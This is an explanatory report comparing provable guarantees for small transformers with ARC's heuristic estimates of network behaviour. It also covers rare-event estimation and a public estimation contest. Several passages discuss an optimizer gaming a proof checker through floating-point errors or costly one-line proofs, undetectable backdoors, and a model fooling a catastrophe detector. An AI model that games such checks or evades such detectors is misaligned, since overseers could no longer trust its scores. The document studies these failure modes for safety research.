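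The verification results are modest so far. On 30 cases from a standard set for handwritten-digit networks, Lean certified none using plain intervals and six using a more refined method. An outside solver reported 13, but these count as Lean results only if the Lean checker repeats the calculation. Even the six are not theorems in the fullest sense, because the checker used Lean's fast floating-point numbers, whose arithmetic the kernel can't examine.

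Using the exact definition of 32-bit arithmetic avoids that assumption but is extremely slow. A small search for counterexamples to a neural controller's safety conditions took about 1,212 seconds this way, roughly 80,000 times as long as the 0.015 seconds it took in ordinary Python. The comparison is rough, and better software could narrow the gap, but for now the exact definition is practical only for very short computations, which is another reason to want compact proofs.

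### What AI-written proofs change

In early 2025, Gross told Filan that leading AI models could already reason well enough to write routine proofs about software, and that most of the remaining work was engineering. One difficulty was that a small mistake invalidates a proof, though it often leaves code mostly working. But a proof assistant reports in some detail where a proof fails, and a model can use the report to repair it. By late 2026, AI systems were writing machine-checked proofs of major mathematical results. In a smaller example from this field, Ladner and Althoff used generative AI tools to formalize their proofs in Lean.

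This should make the general argument much easier to produce. For Max-of-K, an AI system could translate $Q$ from paper into Lean, rewrite $C$ there, and prove that the code does what $Q$ assumes. Parts of that work should carry over to other networks. According to Gross, the tedious methods for bounding error in Max-of-K were exactly the same in the later work on permutations and modular addition. An AI system could also try far more than the 102 versions of $C$ that people wrote.

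Once someone has chosen $C$, running it over the weights takes the same number of operations whether a person or an AI wrote the argument. Formalizing an argument doesn't improve its bound either, so a Lean version of the loosest Max-of-K proofs would be just as loose.

An AI system might find a better argument, for example by finding a compact description of the copying table, which people have not managed to do. But a short proof may not exist for structureless error.

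Proof assistants may also be a bottleneck. In a doctoral thesis, Gross found that checking time can grow much faster than the code under verification. By one extrapolation, a single check would have taken more than 4 million years. Gross attributed almost all of the slowness to the design of proof assistants rather than the difficulty of the proofs, so it may be fixable.

Gross expects AI-written proofs to be more useful for software that AI systems write than for the AI systems themselves. An AI model could write a small, predictable program for a critical job, along with a proof that the program is safe. Filan objected that many critical jobs, such as landing a plane, still involve people because nobody has written a program that does them as well. For those jobs, the best automated system might be a messy network. Gross agreed this was possible and suggested simplifying the network, then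 having an AI system write a new version that works on the same principles but is easier to prove things about.

### Proofs as a target for automated interpretability

Gross also wants to use proofs to grade explanations that AI systems produce. It is hard to know how far to trust automatic feature labels, for instance. Training a model to get better scores might only teach it to exploit the scoring method, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Gross told Filan that proofs give a powerful optimizer "a solid target that it can't Goodhart against". The optimizer would have to produce a short proof of a tight bound on a network's performance, and a program would check the proof.

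This does remove one obvious way to cheat. A persuasive but false description can earn a high rating from a person or a language model, but here it would only loosen the bound or lengthen the proof.

The score still has weak points. An optimizer under enough pressure would search for errors in the checker, and floating-point arithmetic is an obvious source of them, so rounding errors that hardly matter in ordinary research would need a proper solution here. If the optimizer could also retrain the network to make the proof easier, it might end up with something like the three-number trick.

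A proof's length doesn't always reflect how much work it takes to check. Gross and colleagues allow only proof systems in which checking time grows in proportion to the length of the proof. Lean's logic doesn't meet this condition, because a short line can make the checker run an enormous calculation. An AI system could submit a one-line proof that amounts to "run the network on every input". The remedy is to count the checker's steps instead of the length of the text, as Gross and colleagues suggest for such proof systems.

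A more serious problem is that a good score may not require much understanding. Gross says that finding reasonably short proofs requires understanding, which seems right for the shortest Max-of-K proofs. But the cubic proof made by far the largest saving over brute force with very little understanding. An optimizer might find many similar savings, by using the architecture or merging similar cases, before it had to learn anything interesting about the network. The score would also have to specify how to trade length against tightness, since an empty proof is as short as possible but certifies 0%.

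Filan worried about reading such a proof and not feeling enlightened. Gross replied that a compact proof would at least show that a compact explanation exists, though it would still have to be translated into terms a person can follow. This is reasonable if the proof is short enough to read, but "compact" in this work only means shorter than a proof that runs the network on every input. The cubic proof counts as compact even though it requires checking about 180,000 cases.

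Choosing the theorem is also difficult, because nobody can state "this model is safe" precisely. Gross suggested proving a crude substitute, for instance that a second AI model would judge every output to be safe. The second model could judge an output to be safe when it isn't. Gross replied that a sufficiently compact proof would reveal why the outputs look safe, and a person could then judge whether the reason is good. The proof could also cover all texts up to some length, to catch rare failures. Filan said this made the approach look less promising, because finding such a compact proof would be so great an achievement that the other problems would seem small in comparison. Gross thought the pessimism was warranted.

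Gross compared this to a proof that a web browser never prints a document unless the user clicks "print". Proving this seemingly trivial property would also rule out every attack that lets a stranger run arbitrary code, since such code could print something. A proof that the browser rarely prints by itself would not rule out these attacks, and the accuracy bounds for small transformers are closer to this weaker kind of proof.

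A more immediate difficulty with large models is that an optimizer may find only proofs that give vacuous bounds. All its explanations would then get the same score, and it would have nothing to learn from. Even a partly correct explanation can score zero, as the coset account of the permutation networks did. One could instead reward partial progress, for example by measuring how much a crosscoder's features interact, but a checker would no longer guarantee the result, and the optimizer could exploit the measure.

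## The case for estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) supported the Max-of-K work but drew a more pessimistic conclusion from it than Gross did. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, published alongside the Max-of-K results in 2024, argues that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal because the notion of proof is too strict. ARC still wants to understand a network well enough to predict its behaviour, but with a best estimate instead of a proved bound.

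### Why proof may ask for too much

A proof has to bound every way the parts of a network could interact, including interactions unrelated to the behaviour in question. ARC's example is an image classifier in which a 5-by-5 grid of weights connects an early curve-detecting neuron to a later one. Interpretability researchers explain the later neuron by looking at that grid. To prove anything about the later neuron, they would also have to show that no "anti-curve detector" elsewhere in the network cancels the early neuron's signal. In practice, they assume there is no such detector unless somebody finds one.

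Mathematicians have the same trouble proving that something lacks structure. The digits of π look random, so about a tenth of them should be 0. When ARC wrote, mathematicians considered a proof of this out of reach, because it would have to rule out every pattern that could make zeros rarer or more common.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, argue that unprovable truths of this kind are probably the norm. Suppose a function $f$ gives 0 or 1 for each whole number, with no pattern and no preference for either. It is almost certainly true that, for every $N$ above 100, more than 1% of the first $N$ values are ones, but a proof would need some structure in $f$. In their view, mathematicians prove so much because they choose areas with the right kind of structure.

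Brute force always gives a proof for a network with a limited input length, so the only worry is that every proof may be too long to use.

### Presuming independence

Christiano and colleagues propose to reason as mathematicians do when they can't find a proof. If nobody has pointed out a relation between two quantities $X$ and $Y$, we presume that

$$\mathbb{E}[XY] = \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y],$$

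and revise the estimate if someone later finds a relation.

For instance, we can estimate how many pairs of primes below a million differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. Near a number $x$, about one number in $\ln x$ is prime. If we treat the primality of $x$ and $x+2$ as unrelated, each $x$ starts such a pair with probability $1/\ln^2 x$, so we expect about 6,200 pairs. But if $x$ is an odd prime, $x+2$ is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. This correction and similar ones for divisibility by 3, 5 and so on raise the estimate by about 32%, to roughly 8,250. The true number is 8,169.

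For primes that differ by 1, the first step again gives about 6,200 pairs. The only such pair is actually 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

Presuming independence can also give a wrong estimate in a network. If $x$ is spread evenly over $[-1, 1]$, the neurons $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ each output $\tfrac14$ on average, so the presumption gives $\tfrac1{16}$ for the average of their product. The true average is 0, because they never fire together. The average of their sum is exactly $\tfrac12$, since averages add whether or not the quantities are independent.

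Estimates can also improve over several rounds. In *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, Gabriel Wu (2025) estimates the number of valid Sudoku grids, in which every row, column and 3-by-3 box contains each digit once. Treating all 27 constraints as independent gives an estimate of 0.00003 grids. Starting from grids whose boxes are correct, and treating the rows and columns as independent, gives about 15,000, still far below the true number of about $7 \times 10^{21}$.

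The main relation still missing is that three boxes side by side contain each digit three times, so if two of their rows are correct, the third must be too. The same holds for columns. Including this relation brings the estimate to $6.66 \times 10^{21}$, within 0.3% of the truth. The estimate of 15,000 was too low by a factor of more than $10^{17}$, and the error could not be detected from the calculation itself.

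ARC calls this kind of estimate a heuristic explanation and wants it to come from the network's structure rather than from a sample of its behaviour. If a circuit with 20 input bits outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested, sampling would suggest that it outputs 1 on nearly all inputs. A heuristic estimate that started at 0.5 would rise only to 0.50005, because the tests reveal just 100 of about a million outputs and the estimator doesn't assume that the rest are similar. Sampling often gives a more reliable number, as Gabriel Wu acknowledges, but it doesn't explain that number.

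No general program can check heuristic explanations the way one can check proofs. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have. For example, its estimate for a sum should equal the sum of its estimates, and irrelevant arguments should not change its estimate. They knew of no estimator with all six. One of their candidates, which tracks only selected correlations, can give a negative estimate for the average of a square, which cannot be negative.

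*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explores the further requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. According to ARC's *Research update* on that work, one formalization of this requirement ran into obstacles even on two fairly simple problems. The researchers rejected that formalization and left the right definition open.

### An estimate for Max-of-K

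Gabriel Wu's *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024) applies the approach to the Max-of-K transformer. The calculation roughly follows the cubic proof by Gross and colleagues but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. ARC reports that the estimates come much closer to the model's true accuracy than the proved lower bounds do. Even the cubic proof's bound averages only 0.953 for models whose true accuracy is 0.9992.

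The figures aren't strictly comparable. Wu estimates "soft accuracy", the average probability that the model gives to the right answer, and considers only sequences with no repeated numbers. This leaves out about 9% of sequences of four numbers from 0 to 63.

An estimate is also easier to produce than a bound, because it can be wrong in either direction. Guessing 100% for every successfully trained model would be off by less than 0.1 percentage points on average. The comparison shows that a sensible figure can be computed from the weights without the large losses of a worst-case argument. A harder test would be whether the estimate falls when a model has a flaw that nobody has pointed out.

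### Surprise accounting

The length of a proof and the tightness of its bound have no common unit. For heuristic explanations, ARC proposes to measure the counterparts of both in bits, with a method it calls surprise accounting:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise that remains given the explanation}.$$

The first term counts the things in the explanation that could have been different. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is once we accept the explanation. An event with probability $p$ has a surprise of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of one bit.

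ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The top and bottom halves are each a tree of seven gates that reads all eight inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all $2^8 = 256$ input combinations.

With no explanation, each output is like a coin flip, so the total surprise is 256 bits. The explanation starts by specifying that the final gate is an OR, which takes one bit because it could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so the remaining surprise is $256 \log_2(1/0.75) \approx 106.25$ bits.

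The NOT gates also follow a pattern. In the first layer, wherever one half has a NOT gate, the other half does not. In every later layer, the two halves match. Specifying this pattern for all 15 pairs takes another 15 bits. Because of the first layer, corresponding signals in the two halves start as exact opposites, with a correlation of −1. If we assume the AND and OR gates are random, the correlation halves at each layer and is −0.125 at the final gate. The chance that both halves are FALSE is then $0.25 - 0.25 \times 0.125 = 0.21875$, so the final gate outputs TRUE with probability 0.78125.

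The last pattern is that every AND in the top half corresponds to an OR in the bottom half, and vice versa. This adds seven bits, one for each pair of gates.

| Explanation | Bits to explain | Chance of TRUE | Bits remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.5 | 256 | 256 |
| Final gate is an OR | 1 | 0.75 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 0.78125 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
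| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 1 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation is also a proof. By one of De Morgan's laws, "not (A and B)" is the same as "(not A) or (not B)". So if an AND gate and an OR gate receive opposite inputs, their outputs are also opposite. The signals in the two halves are opposite in the first layer, and adding a NOT gate to both or to neither keeps them opposite. The halves therefore stay opposite through every layer, so the OR of their outputs is always TRUE. Because no step assumes independence, the explanation leaves no remaining surprise.

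There is probably no better explanation to find, because the designer chose the top half at random and copied it with everything negated. More generally, ARC suggests that if the total surprise matches the amount of optimization that produced the behaviour, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. The best explanation won't always be a proof. For a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input, treating the output as random is probably the best one can do.

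ARC hopes to set up explanations with adjustable parameters and use gradient descent to minimize their total surprise. This would reward some partial explanations that a proof-based score would not. For instance, noticing the final OR gate more than halves the surprise without proving anything. But the NOT pattern, which is most of the way to a complete explanation, improves the total by only 0.08 bits, so a search guided by the total might not pursue it. Bits were also easy to count in this example because the circuit has a few gates of known types. Counting them for the weights of a language model would require a convention for what each weight could have been.

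### Whether explanations have to exist

ARC's plan assumes that there is an explanation to find. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a "no-coincidence principle", that whatever seems to be an outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason behind it. For example, among the primes up to a given limit, those that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 usually slightly outnumber those that leave a remainder of 1. Chebyshev noticed this in 1853, and mathematicians later found a heuristic reason for it. Christiano and colleagues sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory, and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They were judging their own arguments, so this is fairly weak evidence.

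Neyman (2025), in ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, turns the idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits. These are circuits in which different inputs always give different outputs. The circuits read and output $3n$ bits, and the coincidence is a property $P$:

$$P(C): \text{ no input ending in } n \text{ zeros gives an output ending in } n \text{ zeros.}$$

If $n$ is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If a circuit scrambles its input thoroughly, each of these inputs has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. We would expect about 1,024 such outputs, and the chance of getting none is about $e^{-1024}$, or $10^{-445}$. Some circuits do produce none, but for a reason, such as flipping every bit, which turns ten final zeros into ten final ones.

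The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program $V$, which reads a circuit and a piece of advice $\pi$, such that:

- for every circuit with property $P$, some reasonably short $\pi$ makes $V$ accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no $\pi$ makes $V$ accept.

The advice is meant to point out the structure that makes the coincidence unsurprising. $V$ can sometimes be wrong. For example, a circuit that leaves the first $n$ bits alone and scrambles the rest has about a 37% chance of having property $P$. $V$ therefore has to accept this structure as a possible reason for $P$, even though most such circuits lack the property.

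If $V$ had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. That equality is doubtful, and short proofs for every true specification would require it too. ARC allows $V$ some mistakes in the hope that short explanations can exist where short proofs do not.

The conjecture appears to be still open in late 2026. A forum post, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025), shows that it implies a stronger version of itself under a plausible added assumption. In a comment, Neyman reports that small circuits with property $P$, generated by a method another commenter suggested, had very obvious structure. This supports the conjecture only mildly, since structure is easier to see in a small circuit. Neyman also suspects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out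 that some circuit has the property by chance.

A trained network is a coincidence in the same sense, since random weights would almost never predict text as well. But training searches through many settings of the weights, and a long enough search finds some flukes. ARC's Jacob Hilton gives a rule for how many to expect. Ten bits can specify about 1,000 possibilities, and if each has a 1% chance of happening, about 10 should happen for no reason. Only an excess beyond that needs explaining. By this rule, a network's performance would need explaining only if it were better than chance would lead us to expect from the best of all the random networks that its weights could describe.

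If the conjecture were false, ARC might lose faith that networks can be explained in its sense and change direction. A proof would be less decisive, because the conjecture concerns one property of one kind of circuit and guarantees only that advice exists, not that anyone can find it. People might also be unable to understand the advice, which ARC accepts because it wants algorithms to use the explanations.

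### Errors without warning

A wrong estimate is harder to spot than a useless bound, because it looks just like a right one. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, the first heuristic argument gives a probability of 1 that $a^3 + b^3 = c^3$ has a solution in positive whole numbers, although by Fermat's last theorem it has none. The estimate drops to 0 only when someone points out that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one, which takes mathematical insight. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the probabilities reflect only chance, not the possibility of an overlooked relation.

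This problem may be worst for rare events, which matter most for safety. Christiano and colleagues imagine 15 balls that start on the left half of a frictionless pool table and move in random directions. If we treat the balls as independent, we estimate that any tendency to be on the left fades exponentially with time. But there is a small chance that all the balls start out moving almost straight up and down in separate lanes, so they never collide and stay on the left. The estimate omits this case, which eventually accounts for nearly all of the remaining tendency because its probability falls only as $1/t^{15}$, where $t$ is the time. A network's rare failures could also come from parts that happen to act together.

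True arguments can also make an estimate worse. If $A$, $B$ and $C$ are each 1 or −1 and nothing else is known, the best estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that $A = 1$ raises the estimate to 1, but if $B$ and $C$ are both −1, the true sum is −1. Someone who chooses which facts to point out can usually push an estimate in the wrong direction.

ARC's answer is to search for structure so thoroughly that the conclusion becomes robust. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* concedes that particular heuristic arguments can be badly wrong, but holds that a more sophisticated argument will then explain the failure. Arguments based on the lanes on the pool table and the relation between Sudoku rows are examples. This answer depends on the no-coincidence principle, and it gives no way to tell when the search has been thorough enough. For now, one would have to compare estimates with known results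 on many networks and hope that the estimates are as accurate in cases nobody can check.

### Networks that hide their structure

Someone may also hide structure deliberately. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be rewritten so that it behaves identically but no efficient analysis reveals anything more about how it works. Gabriel Wu applies this to the conjecture, arguing that someone could build a circuit with property $P$ and then disguise it to remove any trace of how they built it. A short explanation might still exist, but an algorithm given only the finished circuit would be very unlikely to find it. Cryptographers have also shown that, in some settings, a classifier can be given a backdoor that no efficient test can detect.

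ARC's main response is to watch the network during training. The network starts with random weights that need no explanation, and each training step changes them slightly. An algorithm could update the explanation after every step, before the new structure becomes too complicated to recognise. If a developer planted a backdoor, the full record of training might show the step that created its secret key. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC aims for an algorithm that explains the network using about as much computation as the training itself, which would roughly double the total.

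This approach works only for someone who has the training record and can trust it, so it wouldn't help a company that receives only the finished weights from a supplier. The approach also assumes that one step of gradient descent can't add much hidden structure, which is plausible but unproved.

Wu also argues that the explanation doesn't have to capture everything. The worst failures would come from a model that deliberately acts on something its developers don't know. An explanation that includes all the structure the model relies on would cover those cases, even if it missed accidental patterns. Wu admits that this argument is informal, and nobody has defined what it means for a model to rely on a piece of structure.

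According to *A Mike's-Eye View*, ARC's researchers don't fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure in a network and using it to correct an estimate, and continued failure would be "a huge red flag". In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who went back to ARC as executive director in 2026, thinks it very likely that good explanations of computational behaviour exist, but gives less than even odds that finding them for neural networks is tractable. The post puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

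### Proofs for some parts, estimates for the rest

Jason Gross sees less conflict between the two approaches. In the interview with Filan, Gross described heuristic arguments as proofs about the structured parts of a network, combined with a default estimate, perhaps based on sampling, for the parts that seem random. Gross stressed that this was a personal view, not ARC's. ARC would object to sampling as a default because it relies on the unexamined parts resembling the examined ones.

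In Max-of-K, for example, one could prove that the main component of the attention table ranks the numbers correctly, and estimate how much the leftover noise disturbs the ranking. Filan suggested computing a random sample of entries in the leftover matrix product and using statistics to bound the rest. Gross liked the idea and was looking for someone to work on it, but noted that different paths through a network can share matrices, so their errors may not be independent, and it isn't obvious how to combine them.

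The result would confine the unproved assumption to the leftover noise, though it would not be a theorem about the whole network. An unnoticed relation in that noise could still make the answer wrong, but researchers would know where to look for it. The proved part would hold even if the estimate later changed.

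## Experiments on estimating behaviour from weights

An estimate can err in either direction, so one close estimate proves little. ARC judges its estimates against random sampling. If we run a network on $N$ random inputs and average the outputs, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by $N$. ARC computes a mechanistic estimate from the weights, without running sampled inputs, and counts it as a success if its error is no larger than that of sampling for the same amount of computation.

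### Sampling and rare failures

Sampling is hard to beat for ordinary averages. Measuring an accuracy of about 95% to within roughly 0.2 percentage points takes 10,000 runs, however large the network is.

Rare failures are hard to measure by random sampling. If a model fails on one input in a billion, we need about a billion random inputs to see it fail once. With a million inputs, there is a 99.9% chance of seeing no failures, and the estimate is zero, just as it would be for a failure rate of one in $10^{18}$. Measuring the rate to within 10% takes about 100 billion runs. Such failures still matter because a popular model may process that many inputs, and an attacker can search for the ones that cause failures.

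ARC wants to estimate how often a model $M$ produces catastrophic outputs, so that a developer could train $M$ to lower that rate. A second system $C$, which might be a group of language models, would investigate each output and return 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if not. The catastrophe rate is then $\mathbb{E}[C(M(x))]$. A model smarter than $C$ could fool it, but ARC treats that as a separate problem.

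In ARC's example, the detector returns 1 only if three conditions hold. Each holds for one input in a million, and an analysis of the model shows they are independent, so the catastrophe rate is $10^{-18}$. About three million samples are enough to roughly estimate the three separate rates, while estimating the catastrophe rate by direct sampling would take about $10^{18}$. This calculation depends on the conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true rate would be one in a million, a trillion times higher.

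The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that a mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well as sampling, given the right explanation of the network. Let $M_\theta(c, x)$ be the output of a network with weights $\theta$, where $c$ and $x$ are two parts of the input. For every architecture there should be an estimator $\mathbb{G}$, and for every $\theta$ an explanation $\pi$ not much longer than $\theta$, such that for every tolerance $\varepsilon$

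$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(\mathbb{G}(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big],$$

and $\mathbb{G}$ takes no longer than about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network. The right-hand side is the error of sampling with that many runs. Without $c$, the explanation could simply state the answer. With it, one explanation has to work for many different questions. The estimator must also be mechanistic, which ARC has not formally defined, so the principle is not yet a precise mathematical statement.

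ARC claims only that estimates can match sampling, because some facts have no explanation. Suppose a circuit reads 100 bits, but only the first ten affect its output. By chance, about 502 of their 1,024 combinations give a 1, so the circuit outputs 1 on 49% of inputs. An estimator can ignore the other 90 bits, but it still has to try the combinations of the first ten. If it has time for only 512 of them, it will do only slightly better than sampling. ARC expects much larger gains for trained networks, because they have more structure.

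### Rare outputs of small transformers

ARC's first experiments on this problem used sampling too. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) fed random strings of tokens, such as hexadecimal characters or pieces of Python code, to transformers with one, two and four layers, and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction. They chose tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, measured using $2^{32}$ (4.3 billion) runs. Each estimation method could use only $2^{16}$ (65,536) runs.

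Two of the methods use importance sampling to search for inputs that produce the token. They draw inputs from a distribution that favours such inputs, then correct for the change. If the new distribution makes an input 1,000 times more likely, each hit on that input counts as 1/1,000 of a hit.

The other two methods extrapolate from the activations on ordinary inputs, without having to find an input that produces the token. The better one, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each final activation vector into two uncorrelated parts. It assumes that the parts are independent, so it can combine the first part of any vector with the second part of any other. This turns 65,536 activation vectors into 4.3 billion synthetic ones.

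Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by QLD. The fourth method, a simple Gaussian extrapolation, was barely better than guessing the same constant for every token. The true values for the rarest tokens are only rough estimates, since a one-in-a-billion token would come up only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation partly because searching for inputs that produce a given output can be infeasible. If a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen hash, though the probability of that hash is easy to estimate. Also, training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate is essentially adversarial training, in which developers find bad inputs and train on them.

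A later method, from *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), also works with activations. It breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. At each stage, the algorithm keeps the activation vectors that come closest to producing the token and generates new ones near them. If one vector in ten survives each of nine stages, the estimate is $10^{-9}$. When overestimates and underestimates count about equally, the method beat the strongest earlier one on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates count much more, QLD can do better because it tends to overestimate. Both methods need activations from sampled inputs, but Wu and Hilton describe QLD as an early proof of concept for deductive estimates because it relies on a presumption of independence instead of a search for examples.

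### A ReLU layer by hand

ARC's clearest success so far is with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies MLPs with $n$ neurons in every layer and random weights drawn from a normal distribution with variance $2/n$. The inputs are independent standard normals. The task is to estimate the average output of one such network over these inputs, given its weights.

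The algorithm summarises the distribution of activations by its cumulants, up to an order $K$ that the user chooses, and passes them from layer to layer. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Third-order and higher cumulants are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far the distribution is from normal. The algorithm computes exactly how each weight matrix changes the cumulants, but approximates the effect of the ReLUs.

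With $K = 2$, we can work through a small case by hand. Take two inputs and two neurons:

$$z_1 = x_1, \qquad z_2 = 0.6\,x_1 + 0.8\,x_2.$$

Both neurons receive a normal input with mean 0 and variance 1, and the covariance between them is 0.6. Write $h_1$ and $h_2$ for their outputs after the ReLU. The mean of each is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}(z)] = \int_0^\infty z\,\frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dz = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.399.$$

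The average of $z^2$ is 1, and half of it comes from positive values, so the average of $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)^2$ is ½. The variance of each output is therefore $0.5 - 0.399^2 \approx 0.341$.

These values are exact, but the algorithm approximates the covariance by multiplying the old covariance by the average slope of the ReLU at each neuron. The slope is 0 half of the time and 1 otherwise, so its average is $\tfrac12$ and the approximate covariance is $0.6 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = 0.15$. The exact covariance is 0.180.

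Suppose a neuron in the next layer receives $u = h_1 - h_2$. Its mean is 0, and the algorithm estimates its variance as $0.341 + 0.341 - 2 \times 0.15 = 0.382$. If we treat $u$ as normal, its average after the ReLU is $\sqrt{0.382} \times 0.399 \approx 0.246$. The true average is 0.178, so the estimate is 38% too high. Using the exact covariance would lower the estimate only to 0.227. Most of the error comes from treating $u$ as normal, when it is exactly 0 for the 35% of inputs on which both neurons are inactive.

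Both errors shrink in a wide network. A neuron that adds up hundreds of others receives an input much closer to a normal distribution. The covariance between two neurons is also typically around $1/\sqrt{n}$, or about 0.06 for 256 neurons, and for a covariance that small the slope rule is accurate to about 2%. Tracking higher orders corrects some of the remaining error. A neuron's variance doesn't shrink with width, so the algorithm must handle variances more carefully than other covariances. When the researchers removed this special treatment and a related correction, widening the networks no longer reduced the error.

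### Where the estimates beat sampling

For a fixed depth, the mean squared error falls in proportion to $1/n^K$. With $K = 2$, the slowest step takes about $n^3$ operations per layer, as many as running the network on $n$ inputs. Sampling $n$ inputs gives an error of about $1/n$, while the algorithm's error is about $1/n^2$, up to a constant that depends on depth. Wu and colleagues prove that, if the network is wide enough, their best version reaches a given small error about $n$ times faster than sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments mostly use ReLU.

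In networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions of the algorithms outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they started to do worse than sampling when they tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. According to Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling because the code isn't optimised for the hardware.

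The method's main weakness is deep networks. The researchers conjecture that the error grows like $(L/n)^K$, where $L$ is the number of hidden layers, and their experiments roughly agree. With $K = 3$, doubling the depth would make the error eight times larger, while the error of sampling doesn't grow with depth.

The method does especially well on rare events. The researchers replaced the final ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3, which makes the average output a small probability. Using as much computation as 5,695 sampled runs, the algorithm had a relative error below 30% for probabilities of about two in a million. It still beat every baseline at probabilities nearly 100 times smaller. Sampling with the same budget would almost always have returned zero. But this is a mild kind of rare event, an unusually large value from a roughly bell-shaped distribution. A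 rare failure that training has built into a model may be unrelated to the shape of such a distribution.

These networks have random weights, so they contain no learned representation or algorithm to reverse-engineer. The results are relevant to the part of a trained network that an interpretation leaves unexplained. In the Max-of-K transformer, the leftover matrices looked like random noise, and the worst-case bounds greatly overstated their effect. Cumulants are well suited to estimating the typical effect of such noise. ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, because every network starts training with random weights. The inductive step would update the estimate after each training step, which ARC expects to be much harder.

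### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the contest platform AIcrowd invited the public to improve on these algorithms. Entrants could use any method, including sampling and code written by AI models. The organisers wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that they strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

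The first main round used random networks with 256 neurons per layer and 32 layers, four times as deep as in the warm-up, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). The computing budget was enough to run each network on about 65,000 inputs.

The organisers report in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) that the best methods in that round tended to be variations of sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1*, an unofficial survey that one entrant compiled with the help of a language model, reports that the gain from ARC's third-order method fell from 46-fold at four layers to 1.3-fold at 32. This is partly because each layer passes on errors in the means almost undiminished, so they accumulate. The strongest published entries instead sampled evenly spread inputs and saved computation by skipping neurons that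 were almost never active. The survey covers only what entrants published, and most of the high scorers published nothing.

Mechanistic methods improved somewhat. In an update to the census, jamesrahenry (2026) describes an entry from Team Puffi that replaces the full set of fourth-order cumulants with a compressed version. It cut the error by 77% compared with ARC's third-order method, but the error was still about eight times that of sampling with evenly spread inputs. The team had more success with a hybrid that used a mechanistic estimate at the ninth layer to correct a sampled estimate of the final output, which lowered the error by about 18%. Another entrant tested the limits of the simplest mechanistic methods by supplying the exact means and covariances at every layer, but the resulting score would have earned only about fifth place.

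The advantage over sampling seen in shallow networks disappeared at 32 layers, and many people working with AI tools did not quickly restore it. This doesn't refute ARC's prediction about the best possible algorithm, since a contest of a few weeks may not find that algorithm.

For the second round, which closed to entries on 17 October 2026, the organisers switched to 16-layer networks with 1,024 neurons per layer to make cumulant methods more competitive. The ratio of depth to width is eight times smaller than in the first round, so the third-order error should be about $8^3 = 512$ times smaller if the conjectured scaling holds. The ratio is now the same as in the four-layer networks where ARC's own method had beaten sampling.

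### From random to trained networks

Low-order cumulants, such as means and covariances, may miss important relations between signals in a trained network. Suppose two signals are independent coin flips, each 1 or −1, and a third is their product. The means and covariances are the same as for three independent coin flips, but all three signals equal 1 a quarter of the time instead of an eighth. Random weights rarely produce such strong higher-order relations, but training can produce them when they lower the loss. ARC hopes to give the estimator advice about which of these relations to track.

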